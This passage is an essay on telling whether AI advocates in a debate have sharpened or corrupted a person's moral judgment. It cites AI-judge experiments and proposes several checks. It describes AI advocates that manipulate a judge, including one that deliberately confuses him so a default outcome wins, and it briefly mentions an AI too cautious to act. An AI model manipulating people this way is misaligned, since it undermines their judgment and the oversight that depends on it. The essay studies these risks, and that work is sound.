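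Philosophy may even have a partial answer key. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that people already know the answers to some difficult philosophical questions, such as that average utilitarianism is not the right moral view. Average utilitarianism judges an outcome by people's average wellbeing, so it implies that adding miserable people improves a world in which everyone else is even more miserable. If the patient found this reasonable after two hours of argument about his father, something would probably have gone wrong. But earlier generations were also sure of some moral answers, and a judge who had started to doubt those would have failed the same kind of test.

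The earlier check for verdicts that depend on order or wording also needs no right answer, but an experiment with an AI judge illustrates its weakness. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 subjective questions, drawn from sets of moral dilemmas and contentious matters of opinion. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, and there were no human judges. The researchers couldn't score the model's accuracy because the questions had no right answers.

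When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in all but one of the pairings. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said and also had the last word. The judge's verdicts were still stable overall. When asked the same question repeatedly, it gave its most common answer about 85% of the time after debates and 78% of the time after hearing one advocate. A judge who tossed a coin would give its most common answer only about 58% to 64% of the time, depending on the number of trials.

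Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs decided many of these verdicts. They didn't measure those beliefs, so one side may instead have usually had the better case. But a judge who ignored both advocates and followed an old bias would be perfectly consistent, while one who learned from the arguments might be less so, because a point can be easier to grasp in one version than in another.

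The same experiment suggests that rating the quality of the arguments won't help either. Carro and colleagues recorded each debater's beliefs before the debates. Debaters won more often when they defended their own beliefs, but another AI model rated their arguments as clearer and more relevant when they argued against those beliefs. The researchers take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, AI models learn from similar data, so the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs and favored the side it already agreed with.

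The patient could also compare his verdict with what he thinks when he is rested and away from both advocates. This would catch the effects of exhaustion or a passing fright. But if he compares it with what he thought on the morning before the debate, every lasting change of mind counts as damage, including the slave owner's, even though his rested judgment was prejudiced. If he compares it with what he thinks two weeks later, he may still be judging by a standard the debate altered. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, ratings had not returned to their old levels by then.

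Dai has proposed a more ambitious version, in which an AI ultimately answers to idealised people who live somewhere safe and familiar, where nobody can manipulate them. One commenter would often trust people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from afar. Another replied that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. The patient might likewise look after his father for a week before deciding. He would learn a lot, but he might also be too tired or too moved to think clearly, and someone would have to decide which effects counted as improvements.

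Asking the judge to describe each position to people who hold it, and checking whether they recognise their own view, would catch different problems. He would probably fail if the debate had confused him or if he had ignored one of the advocates. But a good barrister can state either case without knowing which is right, and someone whose standards have shifted can still describe the old ones. Failing isn't always a bad sign either, since someone who can't make a fair case for slavery may still have good moral judgment.

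Perhaps the most useful test is to tell the patient how the advocates persuaded him and ask whether he still stands by the result. He may change his mind if he learns that one of them mentioned his mother's funeral because it expected grief to move him, but he may be grateful to learn that it asked about weekday mornings because he had never mentioned his wife.

This test would be less reliable against a very persuasive AI. Terwiesch, a researcher quoted in Scientific American, points out that a skilled persuader can also convince you that their ethical advice is good. People may also be wrong about what influenced them. In Landes and colleagues' study, people trusted the AI most when it gave good reasons, even though those reasons had little or no extra effect on their answers.

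The patient might also reject too much. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI becomes extremely persuasive without being reliably truthful, people will lose their justification for beliefs they formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. If you learn that a thermometer is stuck at 25 degrees, you lose a reason to think the room is warm, though you haven't learned that it's cold. A patient who has just heard a superb case for each side has direct evidence that a superb case proves little, so he may be right to feel shaken. But if he discards everything the advocates told him, he also loses the good point about his wife.

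Using several of these tests helps because they fail in different ways. A dogmatist would pass the tests of consistency and rested judgment but would probably struggle to state the other side's case fairly. Someone manipulated by an advocate might describe both sides well but withdraw his verdict once he learned how the manipulation had worked. A person who passed all four tests could still have worse values than he started with.

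### Postponing the verdict

If it is this hard to tell whether the patient is thinking clearly, he should probably be free to postpone his decision or not make one. A month later, he may find that he is no longer persuaded by the thirty invented cases but still cares about the question about weekday mornings.

But waiting has risks, because his father still lives alone and could fall on the stairs. Dai makes a similar point about the creatures in the game. Leaving it running forever isn't a safe choice for the player, because if switching it off would have been fine, she may be wasting resources that could have done more good elsewhere. He also worries that an AI too cautious about corrupting its user's values could end up unable to act, or make a long series of poor decisions that only seem safe.

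Postponement also changes the advocates' incentives. In an ordinary debate, an advocate who completely confuses the judge wins about half the time. But suppose the father stays where he is until the patient decides otherwise, and one advocate argues for leaving him there. That advocate gets its way whenever the patient is too confused to decide. The right to postpone was meant to protect the patient from confusion, but it would give that advocate a much stronger reason to confuse him.

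One remedy is to agree beforehand on what happens during a delay, choosing an arrangement that neither advocate is arguing for and that the patient can easily undo. For example, his father could spend a month in respite care. Setting a date for the decision would also keep the delay from lasting much longer than planned.

Some people might prefer never to hear the other side. Dai notes that cutting off all outside contact would protect someone from manipulation but would be very bad for their moral development. AI could make this isolation much easier by supplying endless novels, lessons and news that suit what a person already believes.

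Societies face a similar choice about how long to wait. Wei Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, or working out what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He thinks at least one of several such problems will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Others who have discussed the idea with him doubt that a good theory of reasoning exists, or that people would accept one that contradicted their deepest beliefs.

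A pause that long would also leave in place any current practices that turn out to be seriously wrong. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues instead for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, once they are aligned and well tested. It claims this would be much better than locking in current values. But an AI that changes its values in response to arguments could also be misled by a bad one, and the people testing it would have no answer key for its moral conclusions either.
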